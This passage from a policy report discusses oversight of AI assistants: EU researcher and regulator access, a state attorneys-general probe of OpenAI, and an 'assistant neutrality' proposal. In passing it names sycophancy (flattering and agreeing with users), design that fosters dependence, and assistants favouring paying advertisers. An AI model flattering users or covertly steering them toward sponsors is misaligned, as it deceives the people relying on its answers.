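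The research must concern risks to society, so a study of loans or news is more likely to be approved than one of running shoes. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism. But *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) warns that legal, technical and organizational barriers still hinder such work.

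Regulators can ask for more than researchers can. Under Article 40 (also reproduced by Prighter), the Commission or the Irish regulator can require OpenAI to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. They could ask whether staff consider advertising revenue when choosing between two versions of a model, something outsiders cannot learn by auditing its answers.

### The American states' inquiry

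American states can also demand internal records. New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12, 2026, according to HNGN's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General Over ChatGPT Ads* (2026). The coalition investigating the company has 42 attorneys general, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). The subpoena's topics include advertising, user engagement, health data, minors, seniors and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them), according to a Wall Street Journal list quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

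It makes sense to ask for records on advertising and engagement together, because they could show whether advertising has affected the whole product as well as individual answers. OpenAI's promise that its answers are independent of advertising may also make the states' work easier, because consumer protection law bans false claims about a product. If advertisers did influence answers, a state could hold OpenAI to that promise without needing a new legal theory like the one the FTC has proposed for hidden political steering.

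Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, explains that the lawsuits eight states filed on October 14 accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while allowing harm to minors. Arizona's claims also cover inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice and design features that foster dependence, but not sponsored recommendations. The claim about professional advice is the closest to the loyalty standard, but it concerns competence, and an assistant could give accurate advice while still favoring whoever pays.

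### Assistant neutrality

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan proposes a narrow set of rules called "assistant neutrality". A 2025 court ruling restricted Google's exclusive contracts for its search engine and assistants, but it did not address how assistants build and present their answers. Srinivasan would use Section 5 of the FTC Act to add four duties:

- Phone and browser makers could still choose a default assistant, but not under an exclusive contract, and users could easily reassign the button or phrase that calls it up.
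- Assistants would disclose the sources they relied on, with links where feasible.
- Rival assistants could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair terms.
- Independent monitors would publish figures on exclusive contracts, access to data and how often answers name their sources.

Making it easier to switch would probably change little by itself, because few Google users moved to Bing unless researchers paid them to try it. Naming sources would help auditors and the few readers who click on them, but it wouldn't fully explain a recommendation, because a model's answer can include a product that none of the retrieved pages mentions.

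The proposal contains no rules on ranking, so officials don't decide which answers are right. But an assistant could fulfill all four duties and still recommend a payday loan to everyone who is short of money. Monitors could partly address this by also publishing how often each assistant recommends companies that pay its operator, compared with similar companies that don't. The public could then see signs of commercial influence without anyone telling the assistant what to recommend.
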